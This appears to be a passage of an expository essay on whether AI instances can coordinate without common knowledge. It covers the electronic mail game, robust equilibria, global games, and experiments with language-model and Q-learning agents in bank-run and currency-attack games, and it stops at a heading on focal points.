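Morris and Shin show that uncertain delays can have the same effect as lost messages if there is no shared clock. Suppose a message takes either no time or one second, with equal probability, and the instances receive the payoffs of the two-instance game every second. If the second instance plans to start choosing B *y* seconds after the message arrives, the first cannot be confident that the second has started until *y* + 1 seconds after sending. If the first plans to start choosing B *x* seconds after sending, the second cannot be confident that the first has started until *x* seconds after receiving.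 So *x* must equal *y* + 1 and *y* must equal *x*, which is impossible, and neither ever starts. A shared clock solves this problem because the first instance can then name a starting time more than a second away in its message.

### Which doubts between AI systems form a chain?

In the electronic mail game, an agent can never rule out that its partner is one step nearer to a situation where someone is bound to choose A. Graded similarity between AI systems could have the same structure. Suppose a developer has released ten versions of a model, and every version except the first follows a convention of choosing B in good states. The state is certainly good. Each instance knows its own version and that its partner is one version earlier or later, with equal probability if both exist.

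Version 1 chooses A. Version 2 assigns probability one half to its partner being version 1, so B is not worth the risk. Version 3 assigns probability one half to its partner being version 2, so it also chooses A. The same reasoning applies up to version 10, whose partner is certainly version 9. Version 8 knows that its partner has the convention and that its partner knows the same about it, but it still chooses A.

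The result changes if the partner is equally likely to be any of the ten versions, whatever the instance's own version is. An instance then meets a partner with the convention nine times out of ten. If versions 2 to 10 all choose B, each of them expects a payoff of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. Version 1 is just as common as before, but an instance can no longer infer anything about its partner's version from its own, so the doubt does not spread.

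Most one-off doubts about a partner's training are of this second kind. In the earlier example with high overlap, an instance with a convention was 95.7% confident that its partner had it too, and just as confident at every further level. That example has only four situations, and the one where both have the convention is more than 20 times as likely as either one where only one does. Neighbouring situations in the electronic mail game are almost equally likely, so an agent that cannot tell two of them apart always gives each a probability close to one half.

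Chains of doubt can also come from noisy measurement. Morris and Shin report that Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme found the same effect when two players each observe the payoffs with a little private noise. Two AI agents that each estimate a market's condition from their own data would be closer to this case than to one with a one-off doubt.

*The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) gives a more general account of when small doubts matter. Kajii and Morris start from a game whose payoffs are common knowledge and consider all nearby games, meaning those in which the payoffs are only very likely to be the same. An equilibrium of the original game is robust if every nearby game has an equilibrium with almost the same behaviour.

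Kajii and Morris find that every strict equilibrium would pass this test if the players' information about payoffs were independent, or if there were a fixed limit on the number of possible situations. In a row of ten situations, if the one at the bad end is very rare, then some situation along the row must be much less likely than the next one away from the bad end. An agent that cannot tell those two apart will be confident that it is in the better one, so the chain of reasoning stops there. Rubinstein's row is endless, so it can begin with a rare event and the probabilities can still fall by only 1% at each step.

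### What a common prior guarantees

The chain can form even if the good state is highly probable. If the state were good 99% of the time, a second instance that received no message would assign a probability of 0.01/0.0199, or 0.5025, to the bad state. It would choose A, and the rest of the argument would follow as before. So there may be no situation in which an event with a prior probability of 99% is common ½-belief.

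Below one half, a common prior does impose a limit. Kajii and Morris prove the bound mentioned earlier for any number of players. For *n* players and the same *p* for each, an event with prior probability 1 − δ is common *p*-belief with probability at least

1 − δ(1 − *p*)/(1 − *np*),

provided that *np* is less than 1. This is the best possible bound. If *np* is 1 or more, they can construct a case in which an event as close to certain as one likes is never common *p*-belief.

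To link beliefs with actions, Kajii and Morris use *p*-dominant equilibria, in which each player's action is best whenever she assigns probability at least *p* to the others playing their parts. When the state is good, "both choose B" is 2/3-dominant and "both choose A" is 1/3-dominant. An equilibrium is robust if the players' values of *p* add up to less than 1. For A they add up to 2/3, so A is robust. For B they add up to 4/3, and the electronic mail game shows that B is not robust. Almost every game with two players and two actions has exactly one robust equilibrium. If such a game has two equilibria in which nobody randomises, the risk-dominant one is robust.

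Changing the payoffs can matter more than improving the channel. In the earlier version of the game, where choosing A alone is also penalized, the threshold for choosing B is only 0.4. A first instance that receives no reply assigns a probability of 0.4975 to its message having arrived, which is above that threshold. There is therefore an equilibrium in which both choose B in 99% of good states, despite the endless confirmations.

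The bound applies only to what Kajii and Morris call simple events. A simple event has one part for each player, and each player always knows whether her own part holds. "The state is good" is simple if one AI instance can see the state, but it may not be if both instances have only noisy evidence. For events that are not simple, the guarantee falls from 85% to 50% in the earlier example, with a prior probability of 0.95 and *p* = 0.4.

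The guarantee also weakens as the group grows. With a prior probability of 0.95 and *p* = 0.3, it is about 91% for two agents and 65% for three. For four agents there is no guarantee, because 4 × 0.3 is more than 1. A common prior may help a pair of instances attempt a fairly safe joint action, but we can infer little from it about whether a hundred will do so when everyone has to take part.

Some games have no robust equilibrium. In one of Kajii and Morris's examples, three players each choose heads, tails or a safe option, and each wants to avoid matching a particular opponent. The only equilibrium is for everyone to play safe. But if there are rare situations in which two of the players have a fixed reason to choose heads or tails, a player who thinks she may be in one of them does best to choose the opposite. Her choice gives the next player a similar reason not to play safe, and so on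 until nobody ever does. Near-common knowledge of the payoffs was not enough to preserve the equilibrium, even though it was the only one.

### Without a common prior

Kajii and Morris also show that the bound fails if the agents have different priors. In one example, there are 2,000 positions in a row, with trouble only at positions 1 and 2. Ann cannot tell position 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on. Bob cannot tell 2 from 3, 4 from 5, and so on. Ann's prior gives each odd position 99 times the probability of each even one, and Bob's does the reverse. Both priors give a 99.9% probability of no trouble.

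Suppose the true position is 500. Ann is 99% sure that it is 499. At 499, Bob would be 99% sure that it was 498, where Ann would be 99% sure that it was 497. This continues to the start of the row, with each step nearer to trouble. The absence of trouble is therefore never common *p*-belief for any *p* above 0.01. Even a joint action with a threshold of two fifths can unravel.

Ann and Bob's beliefs after seeing their displays are consistent with a common prior, for the same reason as in the gauge example. But that prior gives position 1 a probability of about 99%. With a common prior, Ann and Bob could not hold these beliefs if they had been nearly certain beforehand that there was no trouble.

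In *Robust Equilibria under Non-Common Priors*, Oyama and Tercieux (2005) let players have different priors and require only that each player thinks it very likely that the payoffs are mutual knowledge up to some high but finite level. In almost all games, an equilibrium then survives every such small departure from common knowledge only if it is the only outcome that rational players could reach by reasoning about each other. When the state is good, either A or B can be rational, depending on what an instance expects of its partner, so neither is robust without a common prior.

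A result by Oyama and Tercieux is somewhat reassuring for models that nearly share a prior. They report that, in a companion paper, they measured how far the players' priors differ and found that this difference limits how far an unlikely event can spread through the players' beliefs. The difference must be large before an arbitrary strict equilibrium can take over. In the example with Ann and Bob, the two priors differ by a factor of 99 at every position. Two instances of one model that weigh the same evidence slightly differently because of its wording are probably much closer than that, but two models from different developers might not be.

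### When beliefs match only to a finite level

Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved a related result in 2007 about agents who already have their private information. According to Oyama and Tercieux, the result is that in almost all games, if several actions can be rational under common knowledge, each can be the only rational choice for agents whose beliefs match common knowledge up to any chosen finite level. This is true even if the agents have a common prior.

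The electronic mail game is the first half of an example. After 50 messages, the instances have many levels of knowledge that the state is good, and A is their only rational choice. For the second half, suppose the state is certainly good and a developer has built one kind of agent, called step 0, that always chooses B. An instance at step 1 is 90% confident that its partner is at step 0, an instance at step 2 is 90% confident that its partner is at step 1, and so on. Each instance assigns the remaining 10% to its partner being one step above it.

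Since 90% is above the threshold of two thirds, the instance at step 1 chooses B, so the instance at step 2 also chooses B, and so on up the row. An instance at step 50 has dozens of levels of knowledge that the state is good and that its partner has the usual payoffs, and its only rational choice is B.

An experimenter could question the instances in these two examples about dozens of levels of belief and get the same answers in both. To predict what they will do, she would need to know how each chain of beliefs ends. Questioning can verify at most that beliefs match up to a finite level, and in a game like this, that does not determine which action is rational.

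A common prior affects how often the second kind of chain occurs. Each step must be nine times less likely than the one before, so agents would almost never be at step 50. In Rubinstein's chain, each step is only 1% less likely than the one before, so long exchanges are common. A common prior therefore limits what agents do on average, but not what a particular agent may rationally do after seeing its context.

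An outsider usually has even less information than this experimenter. Morris and Ui (2025), in *Incomplete Information Robustness*, study an analyst who knows each player's beliefs only approximately and does not know how different players' beliefs are correlated. They use a generalised potential function, which summarises the players' incentives in a single function, to give a sufficient condition for a prediction to still hold. Someone auditing AI agents would be in a similar position if she could ask each instance what it believed about its partner but could not see how those beliefs were correlated.

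### Agents that stop reasoning early

The argument so far assumes that the instances reason through every step, but real agents may stop after a few. The economists Tomasz Strzalecki (2014) and Terri Kneeland (2016) studied coordination between players who reason only to a limited depth. Such players' choices do not depend on beliefs beyond that depth, so the distant end of a chain may not affect them.

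The effect can be calculated easily for the two-instance game. Suppose an agent of depth 0 chooses B whenever it knows that the state is good, and an agent of each higher depth does what is best against an agent one level below it. The table shows how many messages each instance must have sent before it chooses B, and how often two instances of the same depth both choose B.

| Depth | First instance must have sent | Second instance must have sent | Good states in which both choose B |
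|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 99.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 98.0% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 97.0% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 96.1% |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 95.1% |
| 100 | 51 | 51 | 36.2% |

Each additional level of reasoning requires one more message to arrive. Agents that reason only four levels deep coordinate in 95% of good states, while perfectly rational agents never coordinate.

However, each of these agents wrongly expects its partner to be one level shallower than itself. For example, a first instance of depth 4 chooses B when it has sent three messages and is waiting for a reply. But its partner, also of depth 4, chooses B only if the third message arrived, which has a probability of 0.4975. If the first instance knew that its partner reasoned exactly as it did, it would wait for one more message before choosing B. Its partner could work this out and wait for one more as well. Two copies that know they are copies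 and can follow this reasoning have no obvious point at which to stop requiring another message.

### What people do

People do not behave like the perfectly rational players. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) tested 802 people in a game with the same kind of chain as the ten model versions. Two colleagues arrive at work between 8:10 and 9:10, always ten minutes apart, and each knows only her own arrival time. They want to meet in the canteen, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go straight to her office. The penalty for going to different places could be hundreds of times larger than the penalty for both going to their offices.

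Someone who arrives at 8:50 knows that her colleague may have arrived at 9:00 and be in her office, so the canteen is too risky. Someone who arrives at 8:40 must worry about a colleague who arrived at 8:50, and so on back to 8:10. Going to the office is therefore always the safe choice. But the participants tried to meet in the canteen even when they had only the shallowest shared knowledge, and they kept trying after heavy penalties. Of the participants, 680 were online workers who played for real bonuses, and 122 were students of artificial intelligence who played for imaginary money.

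Limited reasoning did not help these people in the way the table might suggest. One difference is that the canteen game has a shorter chain. A good state in the electronic mail game usually brings dozens of messages, so agents that stop reasoning after four steps are seldom near the point where they would disagree. The canteen game has only seven arrival times, so a pair is often close to that point.

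Other experiments suggest that people do recognise common knowledge when they have it. Thomas and colleagues (2014), as described in *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (Krafft, Baker and colleagues, 2016), found that people attempted a risky joint action more often when they could infer common knowledge. Bolander and colleagues note that in some experiments of this kind, people had trouble telling different finite levels of shared knowledge apart. They suggest that shared knowledge need only be moderately deep before people cannot distinguish it from common knowledge.

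Krafft and colleagues used the data from Thomas and colleagues to compare four models of how people decide. Two rely on reasoning to a fixed depth, and two on common *p*-belief, which a person could recognise from a single *p*-evident event without working through any levels. In the model that best explained the data, people choose the risky action with a probability equal to the highest *p* for which they perceive common *p*-belief. In the electronic mail game, such people would choose B about half the time after a message arrived, because the good state is then common 0.4975-belief, and so they would often take the risk alone.

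### How deeply do language models reason?

The evidence on language models' depth of reasoning comes from simpler games, so it applies only indirectly to the electronic mail game. In a beauty contest, each player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two thirds, wins. Someone who expects random choices, averaging 50, should choose about 33. Someone who expects others to choose 33 should choose about 22, and so on towards 0, the equilibrium.

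*The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Lee and Kader, 2024) tested six models on this game and two others. Most reasoned less deeply than people typically do, although they could usually find the best choice when told what the other players would do. o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason step by step, generally outperformed people.

In *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) tested eight later models, including OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. When the models chose how many steps to reason, they usually stopped after three or four, often because they expected a human opponent to stop early. Most could respond correctly to opponents at much greater depths when the prompt specified the depth. By the calculation above, two agents that stopped after three or four steps in the electronic mail game would both choose B in about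 95% of good states.

But the models' depth of reasoning changed with the description of the opponent. Against a human, they typically reasoned to a depth of two to four. Against an unspecified language model, five of the eight chose the equilibrium, and the other three stopped at a depth of three or four. When the prompt described the opponent as "yourself", all eight chose the equilibrium.

This result is a problem for the view that copies will coordinate easily. In the electronic mail game, limited reasoning lets agents coordinate on B when they expect their partners to stop reasoning early. If models respond to a copy there as they did in the beauty contest, telling two instances that they are copies would lead them to choose A. Similarly, in the version-number example, an instance would have less reason to risk B if it assumed its partner would think everything through than if it expected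 its partner simply to follow the convention.

However, the beauty contest is famous, so a model may give the memorised answer, 0, without working through the steps. The electronic mail game is harder to recognise when it appears as a log of delivery receipts, and a model might not treat the receipts as relevant. Two instances with identical weights may also fail to coordinate if one context describes the partner as a person and the other describes it as a language model, because the instances may then reason to different depths.

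## What do global games predict for systems with shared training?

Noisy measurement can create doubt even when no messages are lost. Carlsson and van Damme studied this in 1993 using what they called global games, where payoffs depend on a state of the world that each player observes with a small private error. Such a game could have several equilibria if the state were common knowledge, but the errors leave only one. Morris and Shin applied the idea to currency crises in 1998, and economists now use it for bank runs and other panics.

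### From two equilibria to one

*Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) starts with an example from Carlsson and van Damme. Two players each choose A or B. A always gives a payoff of 0. B gives θ if the other player also chooses B and θ − 1 if not, where the number θ describes the state. If θ is above 1, B is better whatever the other player does, and if θ is below 0, A is better. If θ is between 0 and 1 and is common knowledge, "both choose A" and "both choose B" are both equilibria. At θ = 1/3, B gives 1/3 if the other player also chooses B and −2/3 if not, which matches the two-instance game in its good state with every payoff divided by three.

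Now suppose each instance reads θ with its own error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both start by treating all values of θ as equally likely. An instance that reads a number below 0 chooses A. If an instance reads exactly 0, there is a 50% chance that its partner read a lower number and will choose A. The expected payoff from B is therefore at most −0.5, so this instance also chooses A.

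The same is true of slightly higher readings. An instance that reads 0.1 expects θ to be 0.1, but it sees a 24% chance that its partner read a number below 0, so B still isn't worthwhile. This argument rules out B for every reading up to about 0.15. The partner can work this out too, which rules out B up to 0.25, then 0.31, then 0.36, and so on towards 0.5. The same reasoning works downwards from 1, where B is certain to be better, and rules out A for readings above 0.85, then 0.75, and so on towards 0.5. The only remaining rule is to choose B when the reading is above 0.5 and A when it is below.

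At θ = 1/3, both instances will therefore usually choose A, although both would do better if they both chose B. In the version that also penalises an instance for choosing A alone, the incentives are the same as at θ = 0.6, and both will usually choose B.

Ruling out B for a reading of 1/3 takes four steps of this reasoning. With an error of 0.01 instead of 0.1, it takes more than 20, because a smaller error means that each step rules out B for a smaller range of additional readings. An agent that stopped after three or four steps, as many models did in the beauty contest, would not complete the argument in either case unless it found a shorter way to reason.

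### Am I above or below my partner?

A shorter derivation starts with an instance whose reading is exactly at the threshold, which must be indifferent between A and B. Its partner chooses B if the partner's reading is higher and A if it is lower. The instance can't tell which is the case, so it gives each a probability of one half. The threshold is therefore the value of θ at which A and B have equal expected payoffs against a partner who is equally likely to choose either. The risk-dominant action is by definition the better reply to such a partner, so it is the action chosen on each side of the threshold.

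Shrinking the errors does not change this. If the standard deviation fell to 0.001, each instance could estimate θ almost exactly, but it would be no better at predicting whether its reading was higher than its partner's.

In a large group, an instance considers its reading equally likely to fall at any percentile, because its error comes from the same distribution as everyone else's. Morris and Shin point out that a player can find the right action simply by estimating θ, assuming that every share of the others choosing B is equally likely, and doing what is best on that assumption. The assumption is wrong for a player whose reading is far from the threshold, but the resulting action is still correct.

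These results depend on the assumption that players start out believing all values of θ are equally likely. But Morris and Shin prove that starting beliefs stop mattering as the errors shrink towards zero, because each player then relies almost entirely on its own reading.

Players may do better if they can talk first. Morris and Shin describe an equilibrium in which both players truthfully announce their readings and choose B whenever the two readings together suggest that θ is above 0. But if each player would gain from the other choosing B regardless of its own choice, each would have a reason to exaggerate its reading, making the announcements unreliable. This problem is unlikely to arise between two instances working for the same owner, but it may arise between the agents of two rival firms.

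A global game replaces common knowledge of the state with common knowledge of how the errors arise. Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016), in *Common belief foundations of global games*, give a more exact condition. They define a player's rank belief as the probability it gives to its own payoff parameter being higher than its opponent's. If the players' rank beliefs are approximately common certainty, each player has only one action it can rationally choose.

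Two instances of the same model could plausibly meet this condition. Neither has a reason to think that its readings are more optimistic than the other's, and each can see that the other has no such reason either. Two different models may not meet it, because one may habitually give more optimistic readings than the other, and each may be unsure whether the other knows this.

### Shared training as a public signal

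So far the instances have had only private information about θ. Shared training could also give them a common starting view, which acts as a public signal. Suppose a central bank fixes its currency's exchange rate, and many AI traders, all instances of one model, must decide whether to attack the fixed rate by selling the currency. The rate collapses if the share of traders who attack exceeds the bank's strength, θ. An attack costs 0.5 and pays 1 if the rate collapses. This is a simplified version of Morris and Shin's currency model, which is a type of game known as a regime-change game.

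If it were common knowledge that θ was between 0 and 1, everyone attacking and nobody attacking would both be equilibria. If traders instead observe θ with small private errors and there is no public signal, a trader at the threshold considers every share of attackers equally likely. She therefore puts the probability of success at 1 − θ, so attacking is worth the cost when θ is below 0.5. The rate collapses below that level and survives above it.

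Now suppose training gives every instance a public signal that θ is probably near some value *y*. This signal has precision *a*, where precision is one divided by the variance. Each instance also gets a private signal of precision *b* from its own documents. This setup assumes that the instances have common knowledge that they share the public signal, which shared training does not guarantee.

In equilibrium, each trader attacks if her private signal is below some cutoff, and the rate collapses if θ is below some critical strength θ\*. When θ is exactly θ\*, the share of traders with signals below the cutoff must equal θ\*. A trader whose signal is exactly at the cutoff must also think that an attack has a 50% chance of succeeding. Together, these two conditions give

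*a*(θ\* − *y*) = √*b* × Φ⁻¹(θ\*),

where Φ⁻¹(θ\*) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share θ\* of the distribution below it. As θ\* increases, the left side rises at the constant rate *a*. The right side rises at a rate of at least √(2π) × √*b*, or about 2.51√*b*. If *a* is no more than this, the two sides can be equal only once, so there is a single equilibrium whenever

*a*/√*b* ≤ 2.51.

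If the ratio is higher, there are several equilibria for some values of *y*. A different cost of attacking would add a constant to the equation but leave the condition unchanged. The table gives two cases with *a* = 4 and *y* = 0.5.

| Precision of the private signal, *b* | *a*/√*b* | Strength below which the rate collapses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.03, 0.50 or 0.97, depending on the equilibrium |
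| 4 | 2 | 0.50 |

In the first case, the same traders with the same information could bring down almost every bank with a strength between 0 and 1, or almost none of them.

Morris and Shin give a slightly different condition for the game with payoffs θ and θ − 1. In terms of precisions, it says that there is one equilibrium if

*a*²(*a* + *b*) / (*b*(*a* + 2*b*)) ≤ 2π,

or about 6.28. With *a* = 4, the left side is 13.3 when *b* = 1 and 2.7 when *b* = 4, so both conditions agree on these two cases. They disagree only when *b* is between about 1.9 and 2.5.

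The conditions count against the idea that a strong common background is enough for AI systems to coordinate. A precise public signal allows more than one equilibrium but doesn't determine which one the systems choose. More precise private information removes the extra equilibria, but its precision has to grow faster than that of the public signal. In the regime-change game, if the precision of the public signal doubles, private precision has to quadruple to keep a single equilibrium.

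Shared training can have a large effect even when there is only one equilibrium. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 4, and training has made every instance slightly more pessimistic about the bank, so that *y* is 0.4 instead of 0.5. The critical strength rises from 0.50 to 0.77. If *a* were 1, the same change in *y` would raise it only to about 0.53. Morris and Shin explain that public news affects behaviour so strongly because each trader learns from it about the others' beliefs as well as about the bank. A small bias that thousands of instances picked up from the same training could therefore matter much more than a larger bias in one of them.

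These conditions are hard to apply to real systems because nobody has measured *a* or *b* for a language model. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, acknowledge a similar problem in economics. The argument for a single equilibrium depends on the relative precision of private and public signals, and it is often unclear what those signals are in real life.

George-Marios Angeletos, Iván Werning and others have studied public information that the agents themselves produce, such as a market price. If traders read their documents more accurately, the price, which everyone can see, will also reflect the truth more accurately. If the public precision *a* rises in proportion to the private precision *b*, the ratio *a*/√*b* rises in proportion to √*b*, so better private reading eventually restores the extra equilibria instead of removing them.

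Information about other agents' actions can have the same effect. *Observing Actions in Bayesian Games* (Kuhle and Grafenhofer, 2019) studies players who get noisy private information about each other's actions as well as about the payoffs. The players can coordinate on more than one equilibrium if their information about actions is precise, but there is only one equilibrium if it is poor, as in an ordinary global game. An instance that knew its partner's prompt might get precise information about its partner's actions by running the prompt through a copy of its own weights.

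### What if the instances make the same mistakes?

The calculations so far assume that the private errors are independent. But instances of one model will probably misread a document in similar ways, and even different models share many of their mistakes. In the game with payoffs θ and θ − 1, these shared errors make the extra equilibria harder to restore, although they might seem to help by bringing the instances closer to common knowledge.

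Let ρ be the correlation between the two instances' errors. The left side of Morris and Shin's condition then becomes

*a*²(1 − ρ)(*a* + *b*) / (*b*(*a*(1 + ρ) + 2*b*)).

With *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, this is 13.3 when the errors are independent. That is above 6.28, so there can be several equilibria. When ρ = 0.5, it is 5, so there is only one.

The reason again concerns rank, meaning which instance has the higher reading. Suppose an instance gets a private reading far above the value that training led it to expect. If errors are independent, it should suspect that its reading is too high and that its partner's is probably lower. If errors are mostly shared, its partner has probably made the same error and has a similarly high reading. The instance is then almost as unsure of its rank as it would be with no public signal, and this uncertainty produces a single threshold.

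If the errors are perfectly correlated, both instances always get the same reading. Provided they can both rely on this, the reading is a public signal, and the second equilibrium returns. The change is abrupt, with one equilibrium at a correlation of 0.99 and two at 1. In practice, agents may not notice the difference, because ruling out B takes many more steps of reasoning when the readings are very similar.

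Two copies with exactly the same input and a deterministic output would have perfectly correlated readings. They would also coordinate without any beliefs about each other, because the same calculation on the same text gives the same answer. But a single extra line in one of the contexts makes their inputs different.

They can also escape if their errors are rare and large instead of frequent and small. Suppose both contexts contain the figure θ = 1/3, and each instance reads it correctly 99% of the time and otherwise gets something unrelated. An instance that reads 1/3 can be about 99% confident that its partner has read the same number, so choosing B at that reading can be an equilibrium. The remaining doubt is one-off, like the doubt about whether a partner lacks a convention, and it does not spread. Global games are therefore a better model of agents that estimate something from vague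 evidence than of agents that copy a number from a page.

### Thirty copies of one model

In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested language models in a game of this kind. A mutual fund has 50 investors, of whom 20 are passive and 30 must decide whether to redeem their shares now or stay. Redeeming pays 1. Staying pays up to 2θ, where θ is the strength of the economy on a scale from 0 to 1, but it pays less if others redeem, because the fund then has to sell assets at a loss. When θ is 0.55, an investor who stays gets 1.10 if nobody redeems and 0.72 if all 29 others do. Staying is worthwhile if no more than 13 of them redeem.

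Below θ = 0.5, redeeming is best whatever the others do, and above about 0.77, staying is best. In between, "all redeem" and "all stay" are both equilibria if θ is common knowledge.

Every investor was a separate call to the same model, DeepSeek's R1-0528, with the temperature (which controls how random its answers are) set to zero. Anand and colleagues ran three rounds at each of 25 values of θ between 0.4 and 1. They chose this model because it shows its full written reasoning, and they used a second language model to extract what each investor expected the others to do.

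In the first treatment, the prompt stated the value of θ. All the investors redeemed when θ was below 0.5, and all of them stayed when it was above 0.77. Between these values, some redeemed and others stayed, even though their weights and prompts were identical.

Their written reasoning at θ = 0.55 shows why. The investors who stayed expected the others to coordinate on the outcome that was best for everyone. Those who redeemed expected the others to play safe, thought each was equally likely to redeem or stay, or considered only the worst case. At higher values of θ, more investors expected the best outcome, but some remained pessimistic.

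Poor arithmetic did not cause the split. In another treatment with the same expected payoffs, the fund could default and pay nothing to investors who stayed. The investors in that treatment estimated how many redemptions would make staying unprofitable, and their estimates were very close to correct at every value of θ. Anand and colleagues suggest that tiny numerical differences between calls were enough to send the model down different, internally consistent lines of reasoning. The copies were therefore not deterministic, even with the temperature set to zero.

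This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim that copies coordinate easily. However, Anand and colleagues consider the first treatment a case of common knowledge, and the prompt did not establish that. It gave the investor the value of θ but did not state that the others had seen it or that they were copies. An investor that knew both facts might have behaved differently.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. When Anand and colleagues removed all mention of funds and investors, fewer copies chose the action equivalent to redeeming. They suspect that post-training makes the model cautious about money and that the financial wording triggers this caution. Two copies might therefore have different expectations about the same game if their owners described it differently.

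In the second treatment, the prompt did not reveal θ. It said that θ was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that each investor had an independent private signal within a fixed distance of the true value. The distance was 0.01 in one version and 0.05 in the other. For these payoffs, global-game theory predicts that investors will redeem if their signal is below a threshold of about 0.572. In both versions, the share of investors who redeemed closely followed the prediction.

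Disagreement about what others would do also disappeared. At θ = 0.55, with the less precise signals, all 30 investors expected the others to redeem below some cutoff and stay invested above it. Sixteen redeemed and 14 stayed, a split that Anand and colleagues attribute to differences in the investors' signals.

The theory predicts that 21 or 22 of the 30 would redeem at this value of θ, and a count as low as 16 would occur only about 2% of the time. A single round doesn't undermine the general pattern, but 16 is also close to what a cruder rule predicts. If each investor assumed the others were flipping coins, they would switch at 0.558, and about 17 of the 30 would redeem. The two thresholds are so close that the overall pattern of redemptions is a weak test of which rule the model was using. The written reasoning is better evidence that it was looking for an equilibrium threshold.

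Some of the investors explicitly recognised the problem as a global game. Anand and colleagues argue that a model that simply retrieved known solutions from its training data would not have produced the disagreement in the first treatment. That argument does not apply to the second treatment, where every copy used the approach that textbooks recommend. Shared training may have made the copies' expectations of each other consistent by giving them the same way to analyse the problem. The prompt's detailed description of the signals also helped, and Anand and colleagues expect beliefs to vary more without it.

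### Agents that learn by trial and error

Anand and colleagues ran the same game with Q-learning, a much simpler kind of AI. A Q-learning agent starts with no knowledge of the game and tries each action many times. It keeps a running estimate of each action's reward in each situation, and gradually settles on the action with the higher estimate. Anand and colleagues trained 30 agents together over 500,000 plays and repeated the training 25 times.

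When the agents could observe θ, they coordinated better than the copies of the language model. They always all redeemed when θ was below 0.558 and all stayed when it was above. An investor who thinks each of the others is equally likely to redeem or stay would use this threshold, which selects the risk-dominant equilibrium. The agents had no pretraining and no beliefs about each other. They coordinated because they had learned together, an advantage that two language model instances meeting for the first time don't have.

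But coordination was not always good for the Q-learning agents. When the fund could default, an agent that stayed and lost everything lowered its estimate of the payoff from staying, and because it experimented less over time, it had fewer chances to correct that estimate. The agents kept redeeming up to a θ of about 0.85, where staying would have been better whatever the others did. The language model barely reacted to the possibility of default, because it reasoned about expected payoffs. With the less precise private signals, the Q-learning agents also redeemed more often than the theory predicts.

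Yang (2024), in *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, placed two Q-learning traders in a currency-attack game. An attack cost 18 and paid θ if it succeeded. For θ between 0 and 100, it succeeded only if both traders attacked. Attacking is risk-dominant when θ is above 36, twice the cost. Yang held θ fixed and ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. The traders rarely settled on a joint attack when θ was below 36 and nearly always did when θ was well above 36. By contrast, in a comparable experiment that Yang cites, pairs of people coordinated about 60% of the time, and they chose the risky action in only a fifth of those cases.

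When θ varied and each trader had a private signal, the traders learned to attack above a threshold, but not quite the one theory predicts. Their threshold was usually too high when signals were poor and often too low when signals were accurate. It rose with signal accuracy, as theory predicts for these payoffs, whereas people's thresholds fell.

In Yang's study, the thresholds that traders learned varied more between sessions when the signal was public than when it was private. This fits the theory, because with a public signal many thresholds can be equilibria and nothing in the game favours any one of them. In an earlier experiment by Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels, however, a public signal made people's behaviour more predictable. People seem to treat a public signal as a focal point, which requires some idea of what will stand out to others. Language models might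 do the same because they have learned from human writing, but neither study tests this.

Yang also gave both traders a public signal that had nothing to do with θ, and they attacked regardless of what it showed. Yang takes this as evidence that AI traders mistake noise for information. However, the average value of θ was 50, so attacking made sense for traders who ignored the signal. The results also depend on the algorithm's settings. A faster learning rate raised the threshold for attacking from about 36 to about 40, and traders that stopped experimenting early rarely attacked.

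### Sharper crises and mixed models

Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann (2025) used a global game to study how AI would affect financial crises. In Anand and colleagues' summary, the theory is that AI systems process information better, rely on the same data sources and act faster, so markets could move more abruptly between stability and crisis. Better information processing corresponds roughly to *b* in the regime-change game, and reliance on the same data sources to *a*.

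More precise private readings make a crisis more abrupt, even when there is only one equilibrium. Suppose traders attack when their reading of the bank's strength is below a threshold, and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The share who attack falls from 95% to 5% as the bank's strength increases by about 0.33. With a standard deviation of 0.01, an increase of about 0.033 is enough. An observer with a rough estimate of the bank's strength might therefore see no attack until nearly everyone attacked.

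Reliance on the same data can also lead to the problem of more than one equilibrium. *Multiple equilibria?* (Anand and König, 2026) includes disclosure rules among the policies that global games can help evaluate. A disclosure that every AI trader reads the same way increases *a*, so it could make the outcome harder to predict even though each trader would be better informed.

None of these experiments paired different language models. *Ex Machina* used a single model and leaves mixed populations to future research, so it cannot show whether the agreement under private signals depended on identical weights. Two models from different developers might both recognise a global game and choose the same threshold. Or they might start with different beliefs about θ, interpret the evidence with different biases, or use different methods to predict what others will do.

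In Carlsson and van Damme's game, the last of these differences would be enough to make coordination fail. Suppose one model follows the global-game threshold of 0.5, while the other expects its partner to aim for the best joint outcome and so chooses B whenever its reading is above 0. If θ is 1/3 and both read it accurately, the first model chooses A, and the second chooses B alone and loses 2/3. Each would have a good argument for its choice, and either rule would have worked if both models had followed it and known that they did.

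## How do language models match each other without communicating?

People who have to make the same choice without talking often pick whatever stands out. The idea of a focal point comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who described this habit in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). When he asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York City, with no place agreed in advance, many chose Grand Central Station. When he asked them to match a partner on heads or tails, 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails. Two people picked at random from that group would have matched about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for two people flipping coins.

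In 1994, Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden asked some people to answer questions however they liked and others to try to give the same answer as a partner. They distinguished several ways to match. Suppose two people must name the same positive number. They may match by habit, both saying 7 because it is the first number that comes to mind (primary salience). They may reason about each other's habits, each saying 7 because she expects the other to say it (secondary salience). Or they may look for a rule that singles out one number, and both say 1 because it is the smallest (Schelling salience). People can match by habit without thinking about each other, so a high agreement rate is weak evidence of common knowledge.

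### Naming the same city

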